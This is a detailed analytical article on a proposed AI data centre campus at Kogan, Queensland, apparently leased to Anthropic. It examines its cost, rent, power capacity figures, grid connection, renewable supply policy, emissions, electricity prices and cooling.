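| Headline figure | Craze | A$22.2m | A$31.9bn | A$8.0bn |

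The A$14.5 billion is plausible for buildings and their basic plant, though it looks low for Australia. Cheap land and four near-identical halls would help keep costs down. But consultants write economic assessments to estimate jobs and output, and they may leave out costs that matter to an investor, such as interest during construction. The first hall would probably cost more than a quarter of the total, because Zerra DC needs a substation, internal roads and housing for builders before it can open anything, and later halls would use some of the same infrastructure.

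### What the rent might look like

The Kentucky lease, whose price is public, also gives a sense of the rent. In July, Anthropic agreed to pay US$19 billion over 20 years for the 401 MW, which is US$950 million a year, or about US$2.4 million per megawatt. As an illustration, one 360 MW hall at Kogan would cost Anthropic about US$850 million (A$1.2 billion) a year at that rate. Over 20 years, the rent for that hall would be about US$17 billion (A$24 billion), well above the A$14.5 billion estimate for building all four.

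The size of these rents explains why developers compete for Anthropic. TeraWulf's revenue was US$34 million in the quarter before it announced its Kentucky lease, and the rent would average about seven times that each quarter. At Kogan, a year of rent at the Kentucky rate would equal about a third of the lower construction estimate for one hall, before the landlord paid interest, tax or running costs. Each month of delay past the planned handover would postpone about US$70 million of income.

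Anthropic's actual rent in Queensland could differ a good deal from the US$950 million figure. That figure is an average, and rents in long leases usually rise each year. If the Kentucky rent rises by 3% a year, the first payment for a 360 MW hall on those terms would be about US$635 million. One landlord may also supply more of the cooling and electrical equipment than the other, or include the cost of the grid connection in the rent. A lease of 10 or 15 years would push the yearly rent up, because the consortium would have less time to recover its money than TeraWulf has.

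Higher Australian building costs would also push the price up, as would the greater risk at Kogan if the consortium could make its tenant pay for it. When TeraWulf announced its lease, it was already building on a site with transmission lines in place, whereas the consortium has no permission to start. But Anthropic had invited several developers to compete for its Australian business, and the consortium had a short record and still had to raise money, so it was not in a strong position to demand a high price.

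## The size of the campus and its grid connection

Landlords price data centres by the megawatt, so the size of the campus affects every sum in the deal. Published figures for Kogan range from 1.44 GW to 3.24 GW. They differ mostly because reporters have confused the power for the computers with the rating of the electrical equipment, and because one engineering report allows for two more halls than Zerra DC has applied to build.

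### The buildings

The four halls would stand on a block that now holds a 24,000-head cattle feedlot. Each hall would have 360 MW of computers on about 36,000 square metres of data floor. That is 10 kW per square metre, about as much power as five boiling kettles use. The four data floors total 144,000 square metres, while w.media gives about 195,000 square metres of floorspace for the whole application. The difference is probably plant rooms, offices and loading areas. Even the larger figure is less than 3% of the 725.5-hectare site.

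The first hall's substation alone would be rated at 540 MVA, according to Oladimeji, who lists the later halls as 1B, 2A and 2B. The application also covers batteries, backup generators, internal roads, a concrete batching plant and a temporary village for construction workers. The Queenslander reports that the village would have 1,500 units, and w.media reports that it could house up to 1,500 people. The two figures are consistent if each unit houses one person.

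### 1.44, 2.16 and 3.24

The best-supported figure for the campus's capacity is 1.44 GW. The main planning, economic and transport documents all describe four halls of 360 MW each, and the transport assessment gives the campus's ultimate capacity as 1,440 MW.

The other two figures come from an infrastructure report by the engineering firm HDR in the same application. w.media noticed that HDR had designed the electrical system for six halls. Their IT load would be 2.16 GW, and HDR put their total facility demand at 3.24 GVA. Real Estate Source found two more 360 MW buildings in the planning documents and treated them as a possible expansion.

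The figures fit both this reading and techAU's, which took 2.16 GW as the peak grid draw of four halls. HDR allowed 3.24 GVA for 2.16 GW of computers, and the first substation has 540 MVA for a 360 MW hall, a ratio of 1.5 in both cases. Six halls would have an IT load of 2.16 GW and four such substations would have a combined rating of 2.16 GVA, but the numbers match only because six is 1.5 times four.

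| | One hall | Four halls (the application) | Six halls (HDR's design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 0.36 GW | 1.44 GW | 2.16 GW |
| Total facility demand | 0.54 GVA | 2.16 GVA | 3.24 GVA |

In August w.media asked Urbis, a consultancy that worked on the application, whether the 2.16 GW figure reflected a future expansion or an inconsistency between the documents. The w.media article doesn't include an answer. Sean and Exame, both drawing on papers that Zerra DC filed with the federal environment agency in September, describe a campus of four buildings with about 1.44 GW for computing. Kaye (2026) gave the same computing load on 20 November in *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents*.

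That confirms what Zerra DC is asking for now, but the company may want more later. HDR's engineers may have left room for expansion, since building a large switching station is usually cheaper than enlarging a finished one. Zerra DC would presumably need further planning permission to add a fifth and sixth hall.

### Why the connection is larger than the load

Some outlets have reported HDR's 3.24 GVA as 3.24 GW. Howland (2026), in *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval*, gave this as the campus's maximum power demand. *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right*, a guide by the Australian advocacy group Climate Council, also puts the campus's power use at up to 3.24 GW. The wrong unit is a small error, but the figure also counts two halls that are not in the application, which is a larger one.

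The two units differ because the voltage and current in an alternating supply, which both swing back and forth 50 times a second, are not always in step. When they are exactly in step, all of the power does useful work. Motors and some electronics pull the current slightly out of step, so part of the energy moves between the grid and the equipment without doing any work. Cables and transformers still have to carry the extra current, so engineers rate them in volt-amperes, which are volts multiplied by amperes. Watts measure only the useful power. At a large modern site, this is usually 95% or more of the total, so 540 MVA would be at least 513 MW.

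The difference between MW and MVA therefore accounts for little of the increase from 360 MW to 540 MVA. Most of it must come from cooling, electrical losses and spare margin. For example, if cooling and losses add 30% to a hall's load on the hottest afternoon of the year, the hall would draw 468 MW, or about 493 MVA, leaving 47 MVA as margin. HDR may have divided the increase differently.

A proposed data centre in Southland, New Zealand, caused the same confusion. The Otago Daily Times article *Mystery over true size of power-hungry Southland data centre* listed documents that gave its size as 240 MW, 280 MW, 360 MW and 1,000 MW. The developer, Datagrid, explained that 360 MW should have read 360 MVA, the maximum for a planned substation rather than the amount the data centre would draw. That figure is again exactly 1.5 times the IT load, which the planning consent sets at up to 240 MW,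 but the connection Datagrid was discussing with the grid operator was for only 280 MW.

On those proportions, a hall at Kogan would draw about 420 MW, and four would draw 1.68 GW. Inland Queensland is much hotter than Southland, so cooling would take more power. The real peak of the four-hall campus is probably between 1.68 GW and 2.16 GW.

Average use would be lower still, because a developer has to size a connection for the worst hour, when every hall is full, the air is hot and the batteries may be recharging. Existing data centres account for about 3% of demand in Australia's main grid, according to the Climate Council, which cites the market operator. That grid supplies roughly 180 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh, so data centres use about 0.6 GW on average, although the industry has about 1.6 GW of capacity. Many halls are partly empty, and customers often reserve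 more power than they use.

Anthropic would have more reason than most tenants to keep its machines busy, because AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly. techAU reports that the Climate Council assumed 80% utilisation when it modelled the campus. If the computers ran at 80% of their 1.44 GW IT load, and cooling and losses added a quarter to that, the four halls would draw an average of 1.44 GW. The IT load can therefore also serve as an estimate of average draw in annual calculations.

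### A quarter of Queensland, or six million homes

MacroBusiness reported that the finished campus could use up to 47 GWh a day, about a quarter of the roughly 170 GWh that Queensland uses. The share works out to about 28%. To use 47 GWh in a day, the four halls would have to average 1.96 GW, or about 91% of 2.16 GW. That might happen in a heatwave with every machine working, but it is too high for a typical day.

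Hannam (2026), in *Bowen test*, reported analysts' warning that the campus could take as much as a fifth of the state's grid. This fits an average of 1.44 GW, or 34.6 GWh a day, and would also fit a peak of 2.16 GW against Queensland's record demand of about 11 GW. Either way, a fifth is the better figure for four full halls.

Comparisons with homes depend on how much electricity a home is assumed to use. *Lower Wonga (Woolooga) BESS Project Overview FAQ* (2025), from the battery developer Equis, assumes 5,000 kWh a year per home for a project in Queensland. Climate Council's *POLLUTION PIPELINE* (2026) equates 50 TWh with over two-thirds of the electricity that all Australian homes use, which implies a higher figure, at most about 6,800 kWh for each of roughly 11 million homes. The table uses both figures.

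| Average draw | GWh a day | TWh a year | Share of Queensland's use | Homes at 6,800 kWh | Homes at 5,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hall, 0.36 GW | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5% | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |
| Four halls, 1.44 GW | 34.6 | 12.6 | 20% | 1.9 million | 2.5 million |
| The reported 47 GWh a day, 1.96 GW | 47.0 | 17.2 | 28% | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |
| Four halls at full rating, 2.16 GW | 51.8 | 18.9 | 30% | 2.8 million | 3.8 million |
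| Six halls at full rating, 3.24 GW | 77.8 | 28.4 | 46% | 4.2 million | 5.7 million |

The most common comparison, that the campus would use as much electricity as 1.5 million homes, is too low. MacroBusiness used it for 47 GWh a day, or about 31 kWh per home, which is roughly twice what a typical home uses. techAU used it for the 2.16 GW peak, which implies even more per home. The figure may come from a rule of thumb that 1 MW supplies 1,000 homes, which New Zealand's energy efficiency agency used in the Southland case. At that rate, 1.44 GW would supply 1.44 million homes.

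Greenpeace Australia Pacific, by contrast, overstated the campus's energy use. Howland quotes its head of climate and energy, Joe Rafalowicz, as saying that the campus would use more energy than six million homes. That would require six halls to run at their full combined 3.24 GW all year and each home to use no more than about 4,700 kWh a year. On the table's figures, the campus in the application would use as much energy as about two million homes, or two and a half million homes with low consumption.

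The Climate Council's modelling also seems to be based on a much smaller campus than the 3.24 GW it cites. The council attributes 8.3 million tonnes of pollution a year to the Western Downs proposal, about a fifth of the total for a set of large data centres. Together, those centres could take just over 50 TWh from the grid. A fifth of that is around 10 TWh, whereas 3.24 GW running all year would be 28 TWh. The comparison is rough because electricity is dirtier in some states than in others. In its guide, the council also describes the 3.24 GW campus as more than three times as large as the Tomago aluminium smelter, Australia's largest electricity user. Tomago uses about 950 MW, so at 1.44 GW the campus would be about one and a half times as large.

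These comparisons are of little use for planning a grid, because homes use power unevenly. The New Zealand agency estimated that 1,000 MW would supply a million homes on average but only 250,000 at the busiest times. A data centre draws nearly as much power at 3 am as at 6 pm, so for the same annual energy it adds far less to the evening peak than homes do, though it also leaves the grid with fewer hours of low demand.

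### Against the data centres Australia already has

Operators normally measure data centre capacity by IT load. AirTrunk, one of the largest, defines it that way in its report *Empowering Australia's Digital Future* (2024). Kogan's IT load of 1.44 GW is therefore the right figure to compare with the capacity of the country's existing data centres, and it equals nine-tenths of their total. Using 2.16 GW instead would wrongly suggest that Kogan would exceed all of them combined.

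Those data centres are mostly small, averaging under 10 MW. Only four exceed 100 MW, according to the same industry count, cited in Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney*. Craze compared the campus with AirTrunk's SYD3 in western Sydney, which has more than 320 MW of capacity and was billed in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. A single hall at Kogan would be about as large as all of SYD3.

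Kogan looks less exceptional beside other planned sites. The industry group counts 52 sites above 100 MW in the pipeline and expects total capacity to reach 3.9 GW by 2030, though Kogan's four halls would equal more than 60% of the expected growth. Developers have announced far more than they will build. In *AI data centre backlash threatens Australia's $70 billion investment boom*, Wright and Liu (2026) put announced and early-stage projects at more than 20 GW and cite the market operator's finding that over a third of the data centres proposed for the main grid were cancelled last year.

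### From Braemar to the servers

The Braemar substation, about 600 metres south of the site, operates at 275 and 330 kilovolts (kV, or thousands of volts), and a 275 kV line already crosses the western part of the block. Under the plans, power would reach the computers in these steps:

1. Lines from Braemar bring power at 275 kV and 330 kV to switching stations that the campus would own. These connect the incoming lines and can cut off a faulty one, much as a household fuse box isolates a circuit.
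2. Transformers in the campus's substations lower the voltage to 33 kV. The 540 MVA substation in the first phase would serve the first hall.
3. Underground cables carry the 33 kV supply to the halls.
4. Battery-backed equipment smooths the supply and covers short interruptions.
5. More transformers bring the voltage down to a few hundred volts for the racks of servers, and circuits beside each chip reduce it to around one volt.

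Power is carried at high voltage for as much of the distance as possible to keep the current low. A hall drawing 540 MVA needs about 1,100 amperes at 275 kV and about 9,400 amperes at 33 kV. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose about 70 times as much at the lower voltage. Engineers therefore put the substations close to the halls and run many 33 kV cables side by side the rest of the way.

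### What the batteries and generators do

During AI training, a data hall's power use can fall and recover within a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Inference is steadier because requests arrive at different times, so the changes in power use partly cancel out, and the swings should be milder if Anthropic uses Kogan only for inference. But a software fault can still stop thousands of machines at once, and a sudden change of 100 MW can disturb the voltage for other customers.

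Batteries can absorb such a change. If a hall's computers suddenly use 100 MW less for ten seconds, the batteries charge with the surplus and the draw from the grid stays level. When the computers speed up again, the batteries supply the extra power while the draw from the grid rises gently. This example involves only about 0.28 MWh, whereas running a full hall for an hour would take more than 400 MWh. A battery that only smooths the load therefore needs very little storage, but it must be able to deliver a lot of power at once.

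Press accounts of the application do not give the batteries' size, which affects what else they could do. *Data centre boom to reshape Australia's energy future*, from the government-owned Clean Energy Finance Corporation, lists lower peak demand and services to the grid among the benefits of batteries at data centres. The campus could draw less power from the grid on a hot evening if its batteries lasted two or three hours, but not if they lasted only a few minutes.

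The batteries would also help when lightning or a fallen tree causes a fault on a nearby line. The voltage dips for a fraction of a second, and a data centre may disconnect itself to protect its computers. If all four halls disconnected at once, the grid could lose more than 1 GW of demand while the power stations kept generating, and its frequency would jump. The Kogan Creek coal-fired station near the site has Australia's largest single generating unit, at about 750 MW, so losing the whole campus could disturb the grid more than losing any one generator. Grid operators abroad are tightening their "fault ride-through" rules, which require large users to stay connected during such dips, according to Renew Economy's *Logjam of loads*. With enough batteries, a hall can keep its computers running through the dip and stay connected to the grid.

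Backup generators cover longer power failures, and the batteries carry the load until the generators start, usually within a minute or so. Full backup for one hall would require 120 generators of 3 MW each for the computers, and more for cooling. Anthropic might accept less backup, since it can send many requests to another site during an outage. The number of generators affects reliability, as well as noise and air quality for the neighbours.

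### What Powerlink must agree to, and who would pay

Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's transmission network, has to agree to the connection. The short distance to Braemar makes the new line cheap, but the network beyond the substation may not be able to carry another gigawatt or two. Powerlink would have to model whether it can, including when a major line or transformer is out of service. A connection agreement would then normally set how much power each stage may draw, from what date, and how the halls must behave during faults.

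The request is large by Australian standards. Transgrid, the New South Wales network company, signed contracts to connect 1.5 GW of data centres in western Sydney, and its 330 kV network there is now nearly full. Kogan's four halls would need at least that much at a single connection point. But Kogan is next to several power stations, so less of the electricity would have to travel far.

The agreement with Powerlink may show the campus's real size better than any planning document. In Southland, the planning consents set the IT capacity but did not limit power use, and the district council said power was not a matter for the consent. If Powerlink agreed to 420 MW for the first hall, or to 540 MW, outsiders would know how much power the developer expects the hall to draw. A signed agreement would also put Kogan ahead of most of its rivals. Wright and Liu found that only 23% of the large centres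 planned or under construction in Sydney and Melbourne had publicly confirmed a power supply or a grid connection.

Exame reports that the developers have promised to pay for a dedicated connection at Braemar and the network upgrades the project requires, and to raise the campus's demand gradually as investment in generation advances. techAU cites reports that Anthropic will cover the connection and upgrade costs. Both accounts could be true, because the developers could pay first and recover the money through the rent. Both also match the general pledge on grid costs that Anthropic extended to Australia in April. But Powerlink can do little to enforce these promises until they are in a contract.

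Even if the promise is sincere, people could disagree about which upgrades the project "requires". New equipment at Braemar clearly counts. But a stronger line 100 km away might serve the campus, a new wind farm and thousands of homes, and Powerlink would have to decide how to divide the cost.

If Powerlink prepared for 2.16 GVA and the consortium stopped after one hall, three-quarters of that capacity would go unused, and other customers could end up paying for part of it. Renew Economy's *Network seeks to charge data centres for full grid connection capacity* reports that Transgrid wants a rule making large users in New South Wales pay for their full connection capacity whether they use it or not. Transgrid's modelling suggests that this would cut transmission costs for consumers by up to 15%. Stephanie Bashir, chief executive of the consultancy Nexa Advisory, objected that networks could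 use such a rule to overbuild and overcharge.

Her objection is fair where a network decides how much to build, but it is weaker at Kogan, where the developer chose a design ratio of 1.5 and would decide when, or whether, to build the later halls. Powerlink could protect other customers by expanding the connection one hall at a time, or by asking for a financial guarantee before building for all four halls.

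## Where the electricity would come from

A connection at Braemar would determine how much power the campus can draw, but not who generates it. The September headlines described the campus as renewable-powered. By early December the companies behind it had talked about buying renewable electricity, but neither Anthropic nor Zerra DC appears to have announced a contract to do so. If the first hall opened without one, it would run on Queensland's ordinary electricity mix, which is mostly coal at night.

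### Promises and planning documents

Like the people who spoke to Reuters, techAU described any renewable contract as still to come, citing reports that the project would seek a long-term power purchase agreement (PPA). Waiting makes commercial sense for a campus without planning permission, because the buyer of a wind farm's output usually has to pay for it even with no building to use it.

Other developers have moved faster. Firmus, which builds AI data centres, signed a 12-year agreement in June with the energy trader Gunvor for 600 MW of "firm" electricity, according to AltEnergy's *Three data centre projects in three states with three differing power plans*. Firm electricity is available at all hours but is not necessarily renewable. The agreement also supports a large battery in South Australia.

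According to techAU, Zerra DC's planning documents allow the early stages of the campus to draw on gas-fired power stations within a couple of kilometres. The publication expects the campus to run on nearby gas in its first years while developers build wind and solar farms. Howland adds that Zerra DC has not ruled out a gas plant on the campus itself. Exame reports that Anthropic made a separate US$3.4 billion deal for gas generators to supply its data centres elsewhere.

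Unless Zerra DC built a private line to the gas-fired power stations next door, buying from them would differ little from buying from the grid, because they already feed the network that the campus would join. The two Braemar stations and the Darling Downs station can generate roughly 1.6 GW between them, and Queensland relies on them when demand is high. If they ran day and night to supply the campus, the state would need other plants for hot evenings.

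The developers' most useful promise is to raise demand gradually as investment in generation advances, because it would tie the later halls to new supply. But investment "advances" both when a wind farm secures finance and when it starts generating, which can be two or three years later. The promise also does not specify renewable generation.

### How a power purchase agreement works

Most large PPAs are financial contracts. Suppose Anthropic guarantees a new wind farm A$75 for every megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces. The wind farm sells its power into the wholesale market. When the market price is A$45, Anthropic pays the wind farm the A$30 difference. When the price is A$120, the wind farm pays Anthropic A$45. The wind farm earns A$75 per MWh either way, and a bank will lend against that steady income much as it lends against a tenant's rent.

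Anthropic or its landlord would still have to buy the electricity for the halls, usually through a retailer. The PPA offsets part of that bill when prices are high. The wind farm would also provide a certificate for each megawatt-hour, and the holder can cancel them to claim that it used renewable power.

A power purchase agreement (PPA) does not require a physical connection between the generator and the data centre. The data centre company Equinix signed a PPA for 115 MW of the Golden Plains Wind Farm in Victoria to cover its 17 data centres across Australia, according to Austrade's *Equinix signs first green PPA in Asia Pacific with TagEnergy*. Equinix has data centres in Perth, whose grid is not connected to Victoria's.

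A campus at Kogan could hold contracts for as much wind and solar power as it uses and still depend on coal. At 2 am on a still night, solar farms produce nothing and wind farms very little, but the data halls need almost as much power as at noon. The grid operator makes up the difference from whatever generators are available, which in the Western Downs include the Kogan Creek coal-fired power station.

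### What "100% renewable" can mean

Companies usually match their electricity use to renewable generation over a whole year. A solar farm of about 1.4 GW would produce the 3.2 TWh that one hall at Kogan would use in a year, and Anthropic could then call the hall 100% renewable.

Matching the hall's use hour by hour is much harder. If the solar farm generates for ten hours a day, it covers only about 42% of the hall's use. The hall needs about 5 GWh for the other 14 hours, more than six times what the battery in the Firmus deal can store. A mix of wind and solar needs less storage because wind farms often generate at night, but a developer matching every hour would still have to pay for batteries or a back-up plant for the worst days.

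Neither method guarantees new generation. If Anthropic bought the output of a wind farm that has been running for years, its reported emissions would fall but the grid's would not, because another customer would lose that power. A contract adds supply only if the project would not have gone ahead without it. Industry and climate groups disagree about how strictly to apply this test. The Clean Energy Council, which represents the renewable industry, wants data centres to be allowed to buy existing types of certificate temporarily while they invest in new plants, Argus Media reports. The Climate Council objects that buying certificates does not ensure that enough new capacity gets built.

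The objection is sound for Kogan, where demand could rise by several hundred megawatts at a time. A temporary allowance would do little harm if it expired before the second hall opened, but one without a firm end date would allow the whole campus to be described as renewable without any new turbines.

Buyers have plenty of projects to choose from. Renew Economy's *Data giant says its happy with renewable mandate* reports that 24.5 GW of wind and solar backed by the Capacity Investment Scheme, a federal programme that underwrites part of a project's revenue, is still in development. Only four of the scheme's 31 wind projects were under construction. Four full halls would use about 12.6 TWh a year, which is about 35 times what Equinix contracted and would take roughly 4 GW of wind turbines to generate. One hall would need about 1 GW of turbines.

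Timing is a harder problem. AirTrunk executive Sabooh Whitelaw said the company can plan and build a major data centre in 24 months. Most wind farms take longer. If Zerra DC waited for its permits before looking for a power purchase agreement (PPA), its first hall could easily open before the wind farm meant to supply it.

### The fight over a national rule

In March the federal government released its Expectations, which include a request for renewable power, and it then set out to make that request compulsory. On 8 May the energy ministers asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the electricity market's rules, for advice on how to do so, as AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) records. Queensland was already the only state that had not agreed to the plan, according to National Account.

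The AEMC recommended that data centres surrender certificates from "new, additional generators" to offset the power they use, the first of four changes listed in its *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way*. The certificates would be a new type that records when the power was generated, so a later government could tighten the rule from annual to hourly matching.

The ministers met on 28 July and agreed to go ahead with a package of reforms. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the renewable requirement, and Queensland dissented from the whole communiqué, according to w.media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements*.

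The dispute then went to national cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders. After its meeting on 26 August, Albanese described a "flexible" approach under which states could choose their own energy mix, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Albanese backflips on renewables for data centres*. Many outlets concluded that Queensland had won. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* reported that the national rules would not force Queensland to mandate renewables. But the communiqué also promised "consistent mandatory standards" for energy, water and land use, which lawyers at Clayton Utz stressed. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) described the outcome as a commitment by all nine governments to national rules.

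The communiqué's wording allowed both readings. Alison Reeve of the Grattan Institute, a policy think tank, thought officials had drafted it carefully so that every leader could claim a win.

Two days later the energy minister, Chris Bowen, gave a narrower account of the deal. He promised binding standards "without exception", requiring 100% renewables backed by "firming", meaning batteries or gas plants that supply power when renewables fall short. States could still argue case by case for an exception for coal and gas plants they own, according to Energy Source & Distribution's *Bowen insists no ‘carve-outs’ in data centre legislation*. A state would have to prove that its power was cheaper than renewables. The Australian Energy Regulator would assess the evidence and the federal government would decide, Bowen told the ABC, as quoted in Country News' *No carve out*.

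According to Bowen, Queensland has won the right to ask for an exemption, which the federal government can refuse. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace, quoted by Howland, was therefore premature in saying that the federal government had given the state a "free pass". But the arrangement Bowen describes is not law. *Queensland insists it will power data centres with coal and gas* (Hannam, 2026) reported that Crisafulli was still "firm" on 23 September about using coal and gas for new data centres. In mid-November, AAP expected draft federal legislation before the end of the year, according to *Dirty data* (The Queenslander, 2026).

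The start date in that legislation could determine whether it covers Kogan. The Climate Council and the Carbon Zero Initiative want the rule to apply to every data centre above 30 MW that begins operating after March 2026, which would include the first hall. If parliament exempted projects that already had permits or signed leases, the consortium would have a reason to hurry.

### Queensland's case for coal and gas

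David Janetzki, Queensland's treasurer and energy minister, defended the state's position the day after the July meeting. He told an energy conference that data centres should be able to find extra electricity "on a competitive basis", and that a 100% mandate would rule out deals that made more commercial sense. He said he strongly supported wind and solar where they could compete. Crisafulli added that the state owns much of its energy infrastructure and so should be free to take a "technology-agnostic approach".

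Queenslanders have already paid for their coal stations, which often have spare capacity after midnight, when a data centre still needs power. Using that capacity could cost less than building a solar farm and enough batteries to last the night. Under a rule that counts only new wind and solar, a developer would get no credit for that saving.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the day. Reeve notes that solar is cheaper than even existing coal for much of that time, that gas is the most expensive form of generation and that new coal costs more than new renewables. Existing data centres get about 70% of their electricity from renewables through PPAs to keep costs down. She also puts electricity at about 10% of a data centre's total spending. If that holds for Kogan, power that cost 20% more would raise total spending by only 2%, and a few months' delay might matter more to Anthropic. Gas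 could cause that delay, since the waiting list for new turbines is years long.

Reeve was less convincing about location. She thought a boom in the north was unlikely because most data centres need to be near big cities, but about two weeks later Anthropic signed a lease 250 km from Brisbane. Her point about cost still holds, since nobody has shown that lower cost would be the reason for running the halls on coal or gas.

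Janetzki's appeal to competition is also hard to reconcile with his government's spending. Renew Economy pointed out that the government had promised almost A$2 billion of public money for coal and gas in 2025. Terra Daily reported that in December 2025 the government repealed targets that would have raised renewables to 80% of the state's generation by 2035, and extended the lives of coal plants. The state owns the coal stations and subsidises their upkeep, so the market is hardly neutral between technologies.

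### How much the campus would emit

After the September announcement Amanda McKenzie, the Climate Council's chief executive, published estimates of the campus's emissions. techAU reports that the council combined its assumption of 80% utilisation with Queensland's current emissions factor, the average amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of electricity on the state's grid. The first step gives the energy:

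1.44 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 10,092 GWh, or about 10.1 TWh a year.

The federal government's recent emissions factors for Queensland's electricity are around 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh. At that rate, emissions would be about 7.1 million tonnes a year.

The Climate Council's November report gives a higher figure of 8.3 million tonnes, which is more than the Stanwell coal-fired station in central Queensland emits. That implies an emissions factor of 0.82 if the campus uses 10.1 TWh. The council may have added emissions from mining the fuel and from losses in power lines, which raise the official factor by roughly 0.1. Or it may have included the campus's cooling. With cooling and losses, the campus would use 12.6 TWh, and the implied factor would be 0.66, close to the official one. Either way, the estimate is reasonable for four full halls on today's grid, and would be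 just under 2% of Australia's emissions.

The result depends heavily on the source of the power. The table uses round, typical factors for each.

| Source of the power | Tonnes per MWh | Computers only, 10.1 TWh | With cooling and losses, 12.6 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal stations | 0.9 | 9.1 Mt | 11.4 Mt |
| Queensland grid today | 0.7 | 7.1 Mt | 8.8 Mt |
| Gas, simple turbines | 0.6 | 6.1 Mt | 7.6 Mt |
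| Gas, efficient combined-cycle plant | 0.4 | 4.0 Mt | 5.0 Mt |
| Grid, half matched by new wind and solar | 0.35 | 3.5 Mt | 4.4 Mt |
| Grid, fully matched by new wind and solar | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Gas has lower emissions than the present grid in this table, though some campaigners treat the two alike. But the emissions factors leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipes, and a gas plant built for the campus would probably run for decades while the rest of the grid got cleaner. The Braemar stations have simple-cycle turbines, so running the early stages on them would reduce emissions only slightly.

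The zero in the last row is a net figure. The halls would still use coal power on windless nights, but the new wind and solar farms would displace coal and gas at other times. A solar farm that adds power at sunny midday may mostly displace other solar farms, so the true figure would be above zero unless the developer also paid for storage.

The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?* estimates that a coal plant producing 1 GW continuously would release about 6.3 million tonnes a year. As a rough check, generating 10.1 TWh at that rate would release 7.3 million tonnes, though the rate, 0.72 tonnes per MWh, is low for Queensland's older stations.

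These figures assume four full halls. The first hall alone would account for 1.8 to 2.2 million tonnes on today's grid. If Queensland halved its grid's emissions factor by 2035, the campus's emissions would halve too, but the state has made that less certain by repealing its renewable targets.

Belinda Dennett of the industry group Data Centres Australia rejected a similar report on data centre emissions, arguing that the same reasoning would count against electric cars and household electrification, which also increase demand. Information Age's *Energy vampires* quotes her as adding that data centres use far less energy than the scattered office servers they replace. Her second point is weak at Kogan, because an AI campus would mostly do new work. A better defence would be that Anthropic would otherwise put the chips somewhere else and cause emissions there. But the US grid emits on average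 only about half as much per MWh as Queensland's, so without new renewables, putting the chips in Queensland could increase global emissions.

### What would happen to power prices

Crisafulli said that the Anthropic deal would add energy to the grid, The Straits Times reported. That can be true only if the project brings more new generation than the data centre uses. For the full campus, that would mean more than 12.6 TWh a year, and neither the premier nor the developers have named a plant that would produce any of it. The Western Downs generates a surplus, as Zerra DC points out, but other Queenslanders already use it.

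Extra demand raises wholesale prices because every five minutes the operator accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last one it needs sets the price for everyone. Suppose generators offer 7,500 MW at A$100 or less on a weekday evening, and demand is 7,000 MW. If a campus adds 1,400 MW, the operator has to call on gas plants offering power at perhaps A$200, and the price of all 8,400 MW rises to that level. At noon the same campus might barely affect the price. *Getting the balance right*, a study by the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, notes that data centres' steady daytime demand could use renewable power that would otherwise be wasted.

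The Climate Council estimates in *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble* that without a renewable requirement, data centre growth would raise wholesale prices by up to 14% in Queensland by 2035. Its figures for New South Wales and Victoria are 26% and 23%. The consultancy Baringa modelled an average rise of 20% across the main grid.

Those figures cover the whole industry, and nobody has published an estimate for Kogan alone. The figures are also for wholesale prices, which make up only about a third of a typical household bill, so a 14% wholesale rise would add about 5% to the bill, or roughly A$90 a year on a bill of A$2,000. The Queensland figure may be too low if the modellers did not expect a campus this large in the state, and it would be too high if Zerra DC stopped after one hall.

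New supply could remove most of the price increase, but the companies would have to pay for storage as well as wind and solar farms, because the expensive hours come after sunset. A rule based only on annual certificates is weak because the campus could meet it with midday solar and still push up evening prices.

### Whether Queensland would have enough power

On 25 August, the day before the national cabinet meeting, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) published its annual outlook for the main grid. AEMO expected data centre demand to rise almost sevenfold over the next decade. It also found that supply should remain reliable into the 2030s if renewable projects are completed on time, Shepparton News reported. That is a significant condition, because only four of 31 federally backed wind projects were under construction in July.

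AEMO's finding also covers a grid that runs from Queensland to Tasmania, which could have ample supply overall but a shortage in one state. Powerlink's forecasts for its own network are a better guide to Queensland, if they include Kogan. If Zerra DC filled four halls in four years, the campus alone would increase the state's electricity use by almost 5% a year.

Queensland is preparing more gas plants. CS Energy, a state-owned generator, plans to build the Brigalow Peaking Power Plant beside its Kogan Creek coal station, according to the Queensland Government (2025). A peaking plant can start and stop several times a day, which suits the few evening hours when supply is tight. But an efficient gas plant running around the clock to supply all four halls would burn about 88 petajoules a year, nearly a fifth of the gas that eastern Australia now uses. In the Queensland Government's announcement,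 Darren Stevenson, who runs the gas producer Senex, mentioned forecasts of energy shortfalls on the east coast.

David Littleproud, the federal National Party MP whose electorate includes the Western Downs, has called for new coal and nuclear plants, but neither could supply the early halls. A new coal station would take most of a decade to plan and build, and *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres could cost taxpayers* (Edis, 2026) estimates that each would cost A$20 billion. Nuclear power would take longer, and federal law bans it. Even Crisafulli, who wants data centres to use coal and gas, declined to back the federal opposition's nuclear policy in September.

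The campus could do more for reliability by using less power when supply is short. AirTrunk has accepted that data centres should cut their demand when the grid operator tells them to, and Anthropic could probably do so more easily than most tenants by sending requests to other sites. If the first hall dropped to half load for the 20 or 30 hours of the year when supply is tightest, Queensland would need about 200 MW less capacity then. Zerra DC could write that commitment into its connection agreement with Powerlink before anyone builds a wind farm.

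## Cooling and water

The campus would need the most power for cooling on hot evenings, when Queensland's electricity supply is tightest. Zerra DC has accepted that drawback in order to use very little water. It plans to seal the cooling liquid in a loop and release the heat to the outside air without evaporation. Rain from its own roof could probably supply most of the water a finished hall needs. Construction would need much more water, and the source of that water is far less clear.

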